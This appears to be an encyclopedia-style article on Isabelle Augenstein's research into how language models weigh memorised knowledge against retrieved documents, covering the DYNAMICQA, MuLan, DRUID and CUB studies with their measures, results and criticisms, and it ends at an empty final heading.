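# Isabelle Augenstein's research on knowledge conflicts and parametric knowledge in language models

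## The research question and the terms it uses

Isabelle Augenstein is a professor of computer science at the University of Copenhagen. Her research group studies how large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, combine information memorised during training with text supplied alongside a user's question. Much of the group's work since 2024 concerns what happens when the two conflict.

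Suppose a town elects Lund as mayor in June to replace Holm. A language model finished its training that spring, and nearly everything in its training data about the town's mayor names Holm. In July, a user asks a chatbot who the mayor is. The chatbot runs a search, finds a newspaper report of the election, and passes it to the model with the question. Will the model answer Holm or Lund?

*Parametric knowledge*, or memory for short, is what a model has stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Contextual knowledge* is information that reaches the model through its input, such as the newspaper report. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model before it answers. Developers use RAG because a model's memory goes out of date and retraining is expensive.

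The conflict between Holm in the model's memory and Lund in the report is a *context-memory conflict*. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, also describes two other kinds. In an *inter-context conflict*, the documents in the input contradict one another, as they would if the search also turned up an old council page that still named Holm. In an *intra-memory conflict*, the model's memory contradicts itself. This could happen here because training data that spans twenty years will contain pages naming Holm and pages naming Holm's predecessor.

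Researchers define intra-memory conflict in two ways. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, defines it by its cause, contradictory versions of a fact in the training data. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) defines it by its symptom, different answers to questions that differ only in wording. The symptom can occur without the cause. For example, a model that never learned who the mayor is, and guesses, will also vary its answers, even though its training data contains no contradictions. Researchers have also studied intra-memory conflict far less than context-memory conflict. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) counts only two notable studies of it, one of which is DYNAMICQA, the Copenhagen group's experiment on changeable facts.

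Augenstein heads the university's Natural Language Processing section. Her group has a background in automated fact-checking and helped build MultiFC, a 2019 dataset of real-world claims for that task. The European Research Council funds much of the research through the ExplainYourself project. Pepa Atanasova co-wrote most of the studies on knowledge conflicts, and Haeun Yu, Sara Vera Marjanović, Lovisa Hagström and Sekh Mainul Islam each led or jointly led at least one.

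### Two earlier findings

When the group began, the literature already held two results that seemed to contradict each other.

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) produced conflicts by editing text. They took questions whose answer is a name, a date or a number, found the passage that contains the answer, and replaced every mention of it, usually with something of the same type. In one example, the edited passage has the United States declaring war on Taiwan in April 1917, and the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War. The model answered Germany, although a model that relies on the passage should answer Taiwan.

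They mainly tested T5, a text-generating model, which they trained on one of two question sets, Natural Questions or the news-based NewsQA. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unedited passage. After training on Natural Questions, T5 rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, and it reverted to the original answer in up to 20 per cent of cases. With NewsQA, the figure reached 75 per cent. Reversion was most common on questions that were in the training data or were similar to those that were.

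Many of the remaining answers were neither the original nor the substitute, so the edited passage often threw the model off without sending it back to its memory. The summary measure that Longpre and colleagues used, the *memorisation ratio*, leaves such answers out:

memorisation ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substitute answers)

A model that gave 20 original answers, 50 substitutes and 30 others would score 20/70, or about 0.29. The ratio rose with model size across four versions of T5, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. But when the researchers added edited passages to the training data, reversion became negligible, which suggests that training can change this tendency.

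Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the editing was the problem, because replacing one name in a passage leaves the rest of it pointing to the old answer. When they replaced Washington D.C. with London in a sentence about the U.S. capital that also mentioned the Washington Monument, ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C.

So they had a language model write the conflicting passage from scratch. Each of the eight models in the study first answered a question without any documents and wrote out the background to its answer. For example, a model asked to name the chief scientist of Google DeepMind might answer Demis Hassabis and describe how he founded and led the company. The researchers then changed the answer to Jeff Dean and had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting it. A separate program checked that each passage supported its answer.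 The researchers also removed every question on which a model changed its answer after seeing its own background text, so that only fairly firm memories remained.

The models mostly followed these passages instead of their memorised answers. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, Xie and colleagues gave the models two passages that contradicted the memorised answer and none that supported it. ChatGPT then had a memorisation ratio of 3.7 per cent and GPT-4 one of 8.9 per cent, and no model exceeded 16 per cent. Two of the smaller models kept their memorised answers more often on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning. When the researchers used the word-swapping method on the same models, much of the earlier resistance returned, so the reversal came from how the passages were written and not from the use of newer models.

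They also reported a strong "confirmation bias" towards memory when the input holds one passage for each answer. Their results support this unevenly. An unbiased model would choose the memory answer half the time, and the eight models ranged from 43 per cent (ChatGPT) to 65 per cent (GPT-4) on PopQA and from 50 to 87 per cent on StrategyQA. For some models, the order of the passages mattered more than this bias. On PopQA, Llama2-7B chose the memory answer in 33 per cent of cases when the passage supporting it came first and in 83 per cent when that passage came last.

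Both experiments used artificial passages. In practice, a question about a mayor will seldom come with a passage in which someone has swapped one name, or one that ChatGPT wrote to support a wrong answer. Augenstein's group addressed this weakness, first with facts that Wikipedia's editors had changed, in the DYNAMICQA dataset, and then with documents from the web, in the DRUID dataset.

### Why not repair the memory?

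Augenstein explained the reasons for the research in a keynote she gave as winner of the Karen Spärck Jones Award, at the European Conference on Information Retrieval on 8 April 2025. The text appeared in March 2026. She starts from the premise that developers build one general-purpose model both for creative work, where invention may be welcome, and for finding information, where it is not.

*Hallucination*, the usual word for unwelcome invention, covers two faults. *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* (Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) separates text that is unfaithful to the input from text that is false about the world. If the search for the mayor had returned a hoax naming somebody called Berg, the answer "Berg" would be faithful but false and the answer "Lund" would be true but unfaithful, so fixing one fault can cause the other.

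One way to make a model more factual is to work on its memory, but Augenstein finds a drawback in each method of doing so. *Self-consistency checking* involves sampling several answers to a question and accepting what they have in common. It relies on the assumption that a model will keep repeating a fact it has learned, but small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the answer. (In the case of the mayor it would fail for a different reason, because the model might well answer Holm every time.) *Continual learning*, in which developers keep training the model on new data, is very costly.

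*Knowledge editing* changes a stored fact directly in the weights, and she lists several problems with it here. Someone has to work out which facts need editing. An edit can also change knowledge it was not meant to change, and it can erase rarely mentioned facts. In 2023 Augenstein and her co-authors had raised the opposite concern, that an edit may change too little. If an editor replaces Holm with Lund, the model's answer about the mayor's party may have to change too. Tests at the time checked little more than a few paraphrases of the edited fact and some unrelated facts that should have stayed the same.

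The other way is to bring in outside knowledge, most often through RAG, which lets the system choose documents to fit the question. But RAG rests on the assumption that the model will reliably use relevant context when it is there, as Augenstein (2026) pointed out in *Understanding LLMs’ Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a talk of 13 May 2026. The results of Longpre and colleagues, and of Xie and colleagues, had already given some reason to doubt that assumption.

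Augenstein still sees uses for language models in fact-checking. In their factuality article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues (2024) hold that the models make factual errors and can easily be used to mass-produce convincing falsehoods, but that they do well at various subtasks of fact-checking. The preprint gives the examples of transcribing speeches, listing the claims in a long document, and spotting a claim that fact-checkers have already dealt with. None of these tasks requires the model to decide what is true. In the preprint, Augenstein and her colleagues are warier of letting it do so, and cite an experiment in which fact-checks by ChatGPT, even accurate ones, did not make people noticeably better at judging headlines and strengthened belief in some false ones. The article has eighteen authors, listed alphabetically, so it represents a joint position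 and not hers alone.

Augenstein also made a broader judgement about the models in her keynote. Her slides, Augenstein (2025), *Understanding LLMs’ Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, dated 8 April 2025, include the line "LLMs are excellent at recitation, not at reasoning". She argued that the models had seen most test questions during training, and that their scores dropped sharply when researchers slightly changed the wording. Results in mathematics have since made the remark outdated. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (October 2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, refuted the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses, two standard assumptions about how hard certain computing problems are. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the write-up that month that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which she and Alman simplified and strengthened.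 The research question still matters, because a model that disregards a report on a June election cannot work out who won by reasoning.

### When context is used, and when it should be

The keynote names a gap in the research with two parts: how models combine context with memory, and when context should overwrite memory.

*Context utilisation* is how far the supplied context moves a model's output in the direction the context supports. In her May 2026 talk, Augenstein insisted that the output must move, not merely agree with the context. If the training data had already included the June election, the model would answer Lund with or without the newspaper report, so the correct answer would not show whether the report had any effect. An experimenter has to compare the model's outputs with and without the context. The group therefore examines the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers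 and how these shift, as well as the answer it finally gives.

Experiments alone cannot settle when context *should* win. The newspaper report should override the memory of Holm because it is newer and newspapers rarely get the winner of an election wrong, but a hoax should not. The earlier studies differ on this question. Longpre and colleagues treated the passage's answer as correct and counted reversion to memory as a failure. Xie and colleagues found that models readily followed the passage, and worried that a malicious source could deceive them.

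Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, argue that a model should notice a conflict, identify where it arises, and give both answers, leaving the choice to the user. The ChatGPT model of the time got both answers right in 3 per cent of cases with a plain instruction, and in 57 per cent with prompts the researchers had designed for the task.

It is also unclear whether a model should always give two answers. Two answers seem right for a question on which informed people disagree, but not for the question about the mayor, where one of them is out of date. The right policy seems to depend on the kind of fact as well as the quality of the document. Augenstein's advice to designers of RAG systems leaves room for this, since she says they should consider when parametric knowledge should be overridden. She adds that larger models and longer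 inputs help but do not resolve the conflicts. At a minimum, it seems a model should be more likely to follow a document on facts that change than on facts that never do.

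## DYNAMICQA: are changeable facts harder to correct with context?

In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that the three models they tested adopted the answer in a supplied passage more often when the fact had never changed than when it had. They concluded that RAG will struggle with the facts that change most often, where it is most needed.

They attribute this to intra-memory conflict. A model that has learned both Holm and Holm's predecessor spreads its probability over the two names, and a report naming Lund has to displace both. Later researchers repeated the measurements on the same questions and got the same result. It is much less clear whether those questions separate changeable facts from fixed ones, or whether conflict in memory is the cause.

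### How the team built the questions

Marjanović and colleagues use *dynamicity* to mean how much a fact varies. They measured it using the editing records of Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata because they could not search the models' training data, which would have been the ideal source.

DYNAMICQA takes its *temporal* and *static* questions from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions with popularity scores based on monthly Wikipedia page views. For each question, the researchers counted the edits to the matching Wikidata entry, such as the one for a film's screenwriter. The *temporal* set contains the 2,495 questions whose entries had more than one edit, with a maximum of 23. The *static* set contains 2,500 questions drawn from those whose entries had no edits.

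Each of these questions comes with two passages. One is a Wikipedia excerpt that contains the answer. In the other, the researchers replaced the answer with a similar entity chosen by a program called Wembedder. This method resembles the word-swapping of Longpre and colleagues and has the same weakness.

For *disputable* facts, the researchers searched the edit histories of articles on Wikipedia's list of controversial issues for reversions, where one editor changes a word and the next changes it back. They used the rival words as the two answers, the two versions of the text as the two passages, and the number of reversions as the measure of how disputed the fact was. A language model wrote the questions, one of which asks which ethnic group lactose intolerance most commonly affects.

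The team filtered out likely vandalism and near-synonyms, and volunteers from the research group then checked every question, which left 694. The volunteers' agreement was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Marjanović and colleagues concede that some misinformation may remain. The full dataset has 5,689 questions with two passages each, for a total of 11,378 question-passage pairs.

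### Measuring conflict and persuasion

To detect conflict within memory, the researchers used *semantic entropy*, an existing measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning. They ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A second model then groups the answers, putting two together only if each implies the other, so that "Holm" and "the mayor is Holm" count as one. They add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and for V groups compute:

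semantic entropy = −(1/V) × the sum of log p(group) over all groups

Suppose the answers about the mayor form two groups, Holm with a probability of 0.6 and Lund with 0.2. The score is then about 1.06. If every answer means Holm and their total probability is 0.8, the score is about 0.22.

The formula calculates an answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes, so a wordy answer raises the score even if it agrees with all the others. The published scores range from about 10 to 19, which implies very small group probabilities. Marjanović and colleagues interpret Llama-2's high scores as a sign that it has the most internal conflict, but longer answers could produce the same pattern.

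Their second measure, the *coherent persuasion score*, captures how far a passage shifts the model's output. They sample ten answers without the passage and ten with it, and group each set by meaning. For each group they average the probabilities that the model gave to every possible token. They then compare each group from the first set with each group from the second, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

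KL(p, q) = the sum of p(t) × log(p(t)/q(t)) over all tokens t

This value is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The score is its average over all the comparisons. In the mayor example, suppose the model sometimes answers Holm and sometimes Lund without the report, but always answers Lund with it. The score then averages a large value for Holm against Lund and a small one for Lund against Lund. An earlier persuasion score, by Du and colleagues, used only the first token of a single answer.

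The coherent persuasion score does not measure which answer the model moves towards, so a passage that pushes it towards an irrelevant name can score as highly as one that pushes it towards the passage's answer. The simple counts of changed answers are therefore easier to interpret. A pair is *persuaded* if the model gives the passage's answer only after seeing the passage. It is *stubborn* if the model gives the same answer with and without the passage, and that answer differs from the passage's.

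### What the models did

The team tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2, each with about 7 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of pairs of each kind.

| | Static | Temporal | Disputable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded, Llama-2 | 78.4 | 61.0 | 63.8 |
| Persuaded, Mistral | 70.5 | 51.6 | 62.5 |
| Persuaded, Qwen2 | 61.5 | 44.8 | 59.5 |
| Stubborn, Llama-2 | 6.2 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
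| Stubborn, Mistral | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Stubborn, Qwen2 | 6.9 | 7.5 | 7.4 |

Temporal facts score 17 to 19 points lower than static facts on persuasion. The disputable questions are harder to compare because they came from a different source and a language model wrote them.

Stubbornness explains little of the gap on temporal facts, since it rises by only 0.6 to 3.2 points. Most of the remaining difference must come from pairs where the model gave neither its first answer nor the passage's. A model that still answers Holm after reading the report and one that switches to the town clerk have both failed to use the report, but only the first appears to have favored its memory over the passage.

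The persuasion scores show the same pattern as the counts, though the differences are small. Llama-2 averaged 6.87 on static facts and 6.59 on temporal ones. When given only the question, the models also assigned the passage's answer a lower probability for temporal and disputable facts than for static ones, so the passage had to shift their predictions further.

They then examined what predicts persuasion within the temporal set. Mallen and colleagues, and Du and colleagues, had already linked it to popularity, reporting that models use context less for well-known subjects, presumably because they have memorised facts about them more firmly. For Llama-2, the persuasion score correlated at −0.27 with the number of edits, at 0.10 with the subject's popularity, and at 0.003 with semantic entropy. The number of edits was therefore the best predictor of the three, but it accounts for only about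 7 per cent of the variation.

A regression combining these predictors on the persuaded and stubborn pairs explained 14 per cent of the variance for Llama-2. One standard deviation more edits lowered the chance that a pair was persuaded by about 8 percentage points, compared with 5 for the popularity of the answer. In her keynote, Augenstein described dynamicity as the strongest and most consistent negative indicator of persuasion across models. Its effect is consistent, but for Mistral the popularity of the answer had a slightly larger effect, at 6 points compared with 5.

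### What was there to override?

A passage can override what a model remembers about a fact only if the model remembers something. The published accuracies without a passage were 7 to 13 per cent, which suggests that the models knew few of the answers. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) reran the experiment and found an error in the code, which had also checked the models' no-passage answers against the false substitutes. The corrected accuracies are 17 to 23 per cent for static facts and 12 to 18 per cent for temporal ones.

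That is still low. Llama-2 answered 23 per cent of the static questions correctly, and only half of the passages were altered, so a correct memory met a false passage in about 12 per cent of static pairs. Even if the passage had won every time, those cases would supply at most 12 of the 78 points of persuasion. In the rest, the passage replaced a mistake or a guess, often with the truth. (Some of the mistakes may be real memories that have gone out of date, particularly among temporal facts.)

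Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, met a similar problem when they gave models false statements about capitals, authors and companies. Some smaller models almost never reverted to memory about who wrote a book, but they could not name any author without the false statement either, so this was not evidence that they relied on the context over memory.

The evidence that temporal facts cause intra-memory conflict is weaker still. Marjanović and colleagues say their experiments verify this, but their entropy scores do not show it consistently. Without a passage, Llama-2 scored 17.7 on static facts and 17.4 on temporal ones, contrary to the prediction. Mistral and Qwen2 scored slightly higher on temporal facts, and Qwen2 scored no higher on disputable facts than on static ones. When Dey and colleagues reran the test, all three models scored higher on temporal facts than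 on static ones, but Mistral's difference was less than 2 per cent, and they too saw no general trend for dynamic facts. The link to intra-memory conflict therefore rests mainly on the edit counts.

### MuLan and the opposite result

Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, working in the same university department, reached the opposite conclusion in *MuLan* (2024). They sorted facts by three types of relation: those with answers that change (the team a footballer plays for), those with one fixed answer (a place of birth), and those with several fixed answers (the countries that border France).

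They kept only facts that a model had answered correctly and with high confidence, so missing knowledge was not a problem. They then gave the model a prompt that began "Imagine that", followed by a false version of the fact, and asked it to complete a sentence about the same fact. Five of the six models accepted the new answer more often for changeable facts than for facts with a single fixed answer. Llama-2 Chat, for example, accepted it for 53 per cent of changeable facts and 40 per cent of fixed ones. The pattern was much the same among the most frequently mentioned subjects, so popularity does not easily explain it.

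The two teams used different questions, prompts and measures. To find out which mattered, Dey and colleagues applied each team's method to the other's questions. They also replaced MuLan's "Imagine that" prompts with Wikipedia-style passages when applying the DYNAMICQA measures. The table shows their percentages for Llama-2 Chat, the only model in all four combinations. Fixed facts here are those with a single answer.

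| Questions | Measure | Fixed facts | Changeable facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DYNAMICQA | Persuaded pairs | 72.5 | 57.7 |
| DYNAMICQA | Successful updates | 44.3 | 26.6 |
| MuLan | Persuaded pairs | 70.4 | 79.5 |
| MuLan | Successful updates | 38.7 | 52.4 |

The direction of the difference depends on the questions, not the measure. Most of the other models show the same pattern, but the base version of Llama-2 updated DYNAMICQA's static and temporal facts about equally often.

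So the disagreement is about what counts as a changeable fact, and DYNAMICQA looks open to criticism on this point. Dey and colleagues found that 1,369 of its 2,495 temporal facts have an edit count of two, the minimum to qualify. Such an edit may only correct an error or add a synonym. The dataset also uses the same relations for static and temporal facts, and some of them, such as who directed a film, do not change. Marjanović and colleagues documented a manual check of the disputable questions but not of the temporal ones.

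MuLan's design also has a weakness, because the facts it compares, such as a footballer's club and a person's birthplace, differ in more than whether they can change. Fierro and colleagues acknowledge that the type of answer may affect the results. Marjanović and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using the same relations in both sets.

Questions with several right answers could also explain both sets of numbers. A film with three producers, for example, is likely to collect several edits even if its producers never change. On MuLan's facts with several fixed answers, Dey and colleagues found that Llama-2 Chat was persuaded in only 56 per cent of pairs and stubborn in 19 per cent, a worse result than for either of the other groups. If many of DYNAMICQA's temporal questions also have several fixed answers, models may resist the passage because more than one answer is right rather than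 because the facts change. Sorting the 2,495 questions by hand would test this.

### Do old and new facts coexist in memory?

Studies that give the model no passage have produced better evidence of conflicting memories. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) used the kind of fact in the mayor example. They collected 8,746 handovers between holders of posts such as head of government or chief executive, and tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. After setting aside records where there was too little evidence that the model had stored the later holder, they counted a conflict when the model preferred the earlier holder by default but the later one once the question specified a date.

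Between 4 and 10 per cent of the remaining records met the definition, which is narrow because it leaves out cases where the newer name wins by a small margin. For 61 to 81 per cent of the matching records, a one-line prompt with a date was enough to recover the newer name. So a model may answer Holm even though it also has Lund in its memory, provided its training data reached past the election. But if so few real handovers produce this kind of conflict, two edits on Wikidata are weak evidence that a given model has one. Hossain and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states to predict which questions would show a conflict, but it did little better than chance.

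In *When Facts Change*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) found something similar in 12 open and closed models, using announcements about cloud-computing services and reports of disease outbreaks. In 32 to 45 per cent of cases, a model gave an outdated answer to an open question but chose the current one from a list. Some of those choices will have been lucky guesses, and recognising an answer is easier than recalling it, so the true share of coexisting facts is probably lower.

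In *Where Knowledge Collides*, researchers looked for where such conflicts arise inside a model. They trained four models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of invented people, some of whom had two different universities or employers. They then compared each model with a counterpart trained on consistent biographies. In both, uncertainty about the answer fell steadily from layer to layer until the last few layers, where it rose again in the model trained on contradictory biographies.

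The researchers repeated the tests with DYNAMICQA and describe those conflicts as real-world ones, but they created the conflicts by training the models further on DYNAMICQA's passages, including altered ones. The experiment therefore shows how a model handles a deliberately introduced contradiction, and leaves open whether the temporal facts had caused one during the original training. Transplanting activity from the consistent twin changed the answer less often with DYNAMICQA than with the invented biographies. In OPT-2.7B, one of the models, the best single-layer transplant succeeded in 30 per cent of cases with DYNAMICQA, compared with 67 per cent with the biographies.

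### Larger and newer models

Marjanović and colleagues tested only models of about 7 billion parameters and expected the effect to be weaker in larger ones. Dey and colleagues checked this with three sizes of Gemma 3, a newer model family from Google. On DYNAMICQA's questions, static facts scored higher than temporal ones on persuasion by 15 points at 1 billion parameters, 18 at 4 billion and 15 at 12 billion, so the gap did not shrink over that range. MuLan's result appeared clearly only in the 4-billion model, which updated changeable facts more easily than facts with a single fixed answer. The smallest and largest models showed almost no difference.

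None of these studies compares how readily models with more than 12 billion parameters accept context about static and changeable facts, so the effect remains untested in models close to the strongest current systems. Fouilhé and colleagues provide indirect evidence from 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters, in which larger models relied more on memory when a prompt contradicted it. Seventeen of the 31 also relied more on memory for countries that people write about often, as the popularity account predicts. That pattern disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, perhaps because a model trained on far more text stores even obscure facts firmly. The effect of edit counts could disappear in such models too.

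They also found that rewording the question could matter more than any of this. In Qwen3-14B, it changed the share of answers that came from memory by up to 95 percentage points. The gap between static and temporal facts in DYNAMICQA is less than 20 points, and Marjanović and colleagues measured it with only one wording for each relation.

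## How models use real retrieved documents, and attempts to improve it

Most of DYNAMICQA's false passages were Wikipedia excerpts with one name swapped. Search engines return messier material, including pages that only partly answer the question and pages that disagree with each other. To study how models use such material, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues built DRUID, a dataset of 5,490 pairs, each containing a fact-checked claim and a passage from the web (*A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2024).

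Augenstein's group found that real evidence rarely moved a model's answer in the wrong direction, although this had looked common in tests with artificial passages. But half of the real passages could not settle the claim, and later work by the group suggests that models handle such passages badly.

### Claims and evidence from the web

The 1,329 claims come from seven sources, most of them fact-checking sites. For each claim, the researchers took one passage from the fact-checker's own summary and up to four from other web pages. To find the web passages, they collected the top 20 results from Google and from Bing, split the pages into chunks of up to 200 words, and used a ranking model to select the most relevant ones. Two crowdworkers then judged whether each passage was relevant and whether it supported or refuted the claim. The crowdworkers agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha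 of 0.71.

One claim is that the HPV vaccine increases the risk of cervical cancer. A passage citing the World Health Organization explains that the vaccine helps prevent the infection that causes the disease, which refutes the claim. Another passage describes a study of how soon rich and poor American counties might eliminate cervical cancer. It is on topic but counts as insufficient to decide the claim.

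Of the passages, 1,760 refute their claim, 909 support it, 2,730 are insufficient and 91 are irrelevant. For 451 of the claims, about a third, at least one passage supports the claim and another refutes it. The experiments gave the models one passage at a time, so they do not test how a model handles conflicting passages.

Hagström and her co-authors compared DRUID with two synthetic datasets used in earlier studies. CounterFact consists of single sentences. For example, it pairs the claim that Geoffrey Hinton works for the BBC once with the same sentence as evidence and once with a sentence that names Google instead. ConflictQA, from the experiment by Xie and colleagues, uses a model's own answer as the claim and the passages for and against it as evidence. Evidence averages 45 characters in CounterFact, 570 in ConflictQA and 745 in DRUID. Hedging words such as "perhaps" are almost absent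 from CounterFact but appear in 37 per cent of DRUID's passages.

Context-memory conflicts were also less common in DRUID than in CounterFact, where supporting evidence always backs a false claim. Answers that Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models in the study, gave from memory contradicted 97 per cent of the supporting evidence in CounterFact and 58 per cent in DRUID. Hagström and colleagues call conflicts rare in retrieved data, but 58 per cent is not rare. However, that figure covers only DRUID's 909 supporting passages, so it amounts to about 530 conflicts.

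### Measuring the use of evidence

For DRUID, the researchers devised the *accumulated context usage* (ACU) score, which, unlike DYNAMICQA's persuasion score, takes account of which answer a model moves towards. The model rates each claim True, False or None (for "cannot tell"), first without the evidence and then with it. If the probability of an answer goes from p₀ to p₁, its shift is the change as a share of the largest change possible in that direction:

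shift = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₀) if the probability rises, or (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₀ if it falls

ACU = (shift of the answer the evidence supports − shifts of the other two answers) ÷ 3

Suppose the claim is that Holm is the mayor, and the evidence refuting it is the newspaper report of Lund's election. The report changes the model's probabilities for True, False and None from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. True falls by 0.4 out of a possible 0.7, a shift of −0.571. False rises by 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, a shift of 0.5, and None does not change. The score is (0.571 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.36.

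By this formula, scores should lie between −1 and 1, but individual examples in the paper score as high as 1.94, which is consistent with leaving the sum undivided by three. The averages probably use that larger scale too, because otherwise the best CounterFact examples for Llama would score below its CounterFact average. On that scale, the mayor example scores 1.07.

Llama and the older Pythia 6.9B used supporting evidence much more than refuting evidence on both synthetic sets. Refuting evidence often produced negative scores, which the researchers call *context-repulsion*, as if the report of Lund's victory had raised the model's confidence that Holm was in office. They rarely saw this on DRUID. They suggest that CounterFact's odd sentences may confuse the models, and Llama's average perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) was 173 on CounterFact, compared with 16 on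 DRUID.

They also conclude that synthetic data inflates context use. That holds for supporting evidence, but the overall averages depend heavily on the prompt:

| | Llama, plain prompt | Llama, tuned prompt | Pythia, plain prompt | Pythia, tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.32 | −0.05 |
| ConflictQA | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| DRUID | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

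Llama made less use of DRUID's evidence than of the synthetic evidence with the plain prompt, but more with the tuned prompt. The researchers chose the tuned prompt, which included three worked examples, for its performance on a sample of DRUID, so it may have favoured that dataset.

No single property of the text strongly predicted whether a model would use it. Llama used long refuting passages somewhat less, and references to outside sources made little difference. In her keynote, Augenstein said that models prioritise contexts that resemble the query. The DRUID paper reports such a correlation for supporting passages in ConflictQA, but only a low one on DRUID itself, so the claim does not seem to hold for real documents.

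The source of a passage mattered more. Both models were more likely to follow refuting evidence from a fact-checking site, perhaps because such sites address the claim directly and state their conclusions plainly. About 41 per cent of DRUID's passages come from fact-checking pages, and half of all its passages were published after the claim. A system checking a rumour on the day it starts would have fewer such pages to use, so DRUID may make the task look easier than it is.

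### Seven techniques for steering context use

Researchers have proposed many techniques for changing how a model uses context, so that it doesn't ignore good documents or get distracted by useless ones. They have usually tested each technique on the problem it was meant to solve. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven techniques of four types on 11 models, from GPT-2 XL to GPT-4.1.

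*Fine-tuning* changes a model's weights through further training. The researchers fine-tuned each model on questions with a relevant, irrelevant or false passage, or with no passage. They taught it to give the passage's answer when the passage was relevant and otherwise to keep the answer it had given from memory.

*Prompting* changes only the input. The simple version tried about a dozen prompts and kept the best. In a more elaborate version, called Multi-agent, the model first judges whether the passage is relevant. If it isn't, the model answers without it. Otherwise, the model answers using the passage, checks that its answer reflects the passage, and revises it if not.

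*Mechanistic interventions* alter the model's internal activity while it runs. The study includes one, PH3, which switches off selected attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Switching off heads that favour memory should make the model rely more on the passage, and switching off heads that favour the passage should make it rely more on memory. These count as two techniques in the study.

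*Decoding methods* change how the model picks the next word. Adaptive contrastive decoding (ACD) computes the model's probabilities with and without the passage, then blends them with weights that depend on how uncertain the model is.

The researchers tested the techniques on CounterFact, DRUID and Natural Questions, using three kinds of passage. *Gold* passages support the correct answer, *conflicting* passages generally support an incorrect one, and *irrelevant* passages have no bearing on the question. With a gold or conflicting passage, a model scores a point for giving the answer the passage supports. With an irrelevant passage, it scores a point for repeating the answer it gave without any passage.

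No technique did best on all three kinds of passage. On Natural Questions, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B scored 74.2 per cent on relevant passages (the average of gold and conflicting) but 46.3 per cent on irrelevant ones. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the Multi-agent procedure scored 59.1 per cent on relevant passages and 73.3 per cent on irrelevant ones. Because the models differ, these figures do not isolate the effect of the techniques. The next table compares the techniques on the smaller model alone, with percentages calculated from the published scores.

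| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Natural Questions | Relevant passages | Irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|
| No technique | 71 | 31 |
| Fine-tuning | 56 | 48 |
| Best prompt | 71 | 29 |
| Multi-agent | 59 | 73 |
| PH3, favouring context | 70 | 27 |
| PH3, favouring memory | 71 | 31 |
| COIECD (a second decoding method) | 68 | 41 |
| ACD | 69 | 45 |

Every technique that made this model better at resisting irrelevant passages also made it worse at using relevant ones, though the size of the loss varied. Multi-agent gained 42 points on irrelevant passages and lost 11 on relevant ones, while ACD gained 14 and lost just over 1. GPT-4.1 showed the same trade-off with Multi-agent, rising from 52 to 76 per cent on irrelevant passages and falling from 69 to 64 per cent on relevant ones. But fine-tuning moved both scores in the same direction for Qwen2.5-32B, raising them for the base version and lowering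 them for the instruction-tuned version.

DRUID provides little evidence about this trade-off because search engines seldom return wholly irrelevant pages. Such passages make up only 17 of the 4,302 test samples (0.4 per cent), so a single answer changes the score on them by about 6 points.

DRUID's conflicting passages are more informative, although "conflicting" here means that the passage's stance differs from the fact-checker's verdict, not that it contradicts the model's memory. In 84 per cent of these cases the passage is insufficient, and the model should answer None. Without any special technique, GPT-4.1 gave the answer that the passage supported in 97.5 per cent of gold cases but in only 47 per cent of conflicting ones. The main difficulty with real evidence therefore seems to be recognising that a document does not settle the question.

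On CounterFact, by contrast, fine-tuning, a better prompt or PH3 often brought models close to a perfect score on conflicting passages. Hagström and colleagues attribute part of this improvement to the default CounterFact prompt, which contained no instructions. On Natural Questions, where the default prompt included instructions, GPT-4.1 followed conflicting passages slightly less often with the best prompt (49 per cent) than with the default (54 per cent).

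### Does adding text to the context help?

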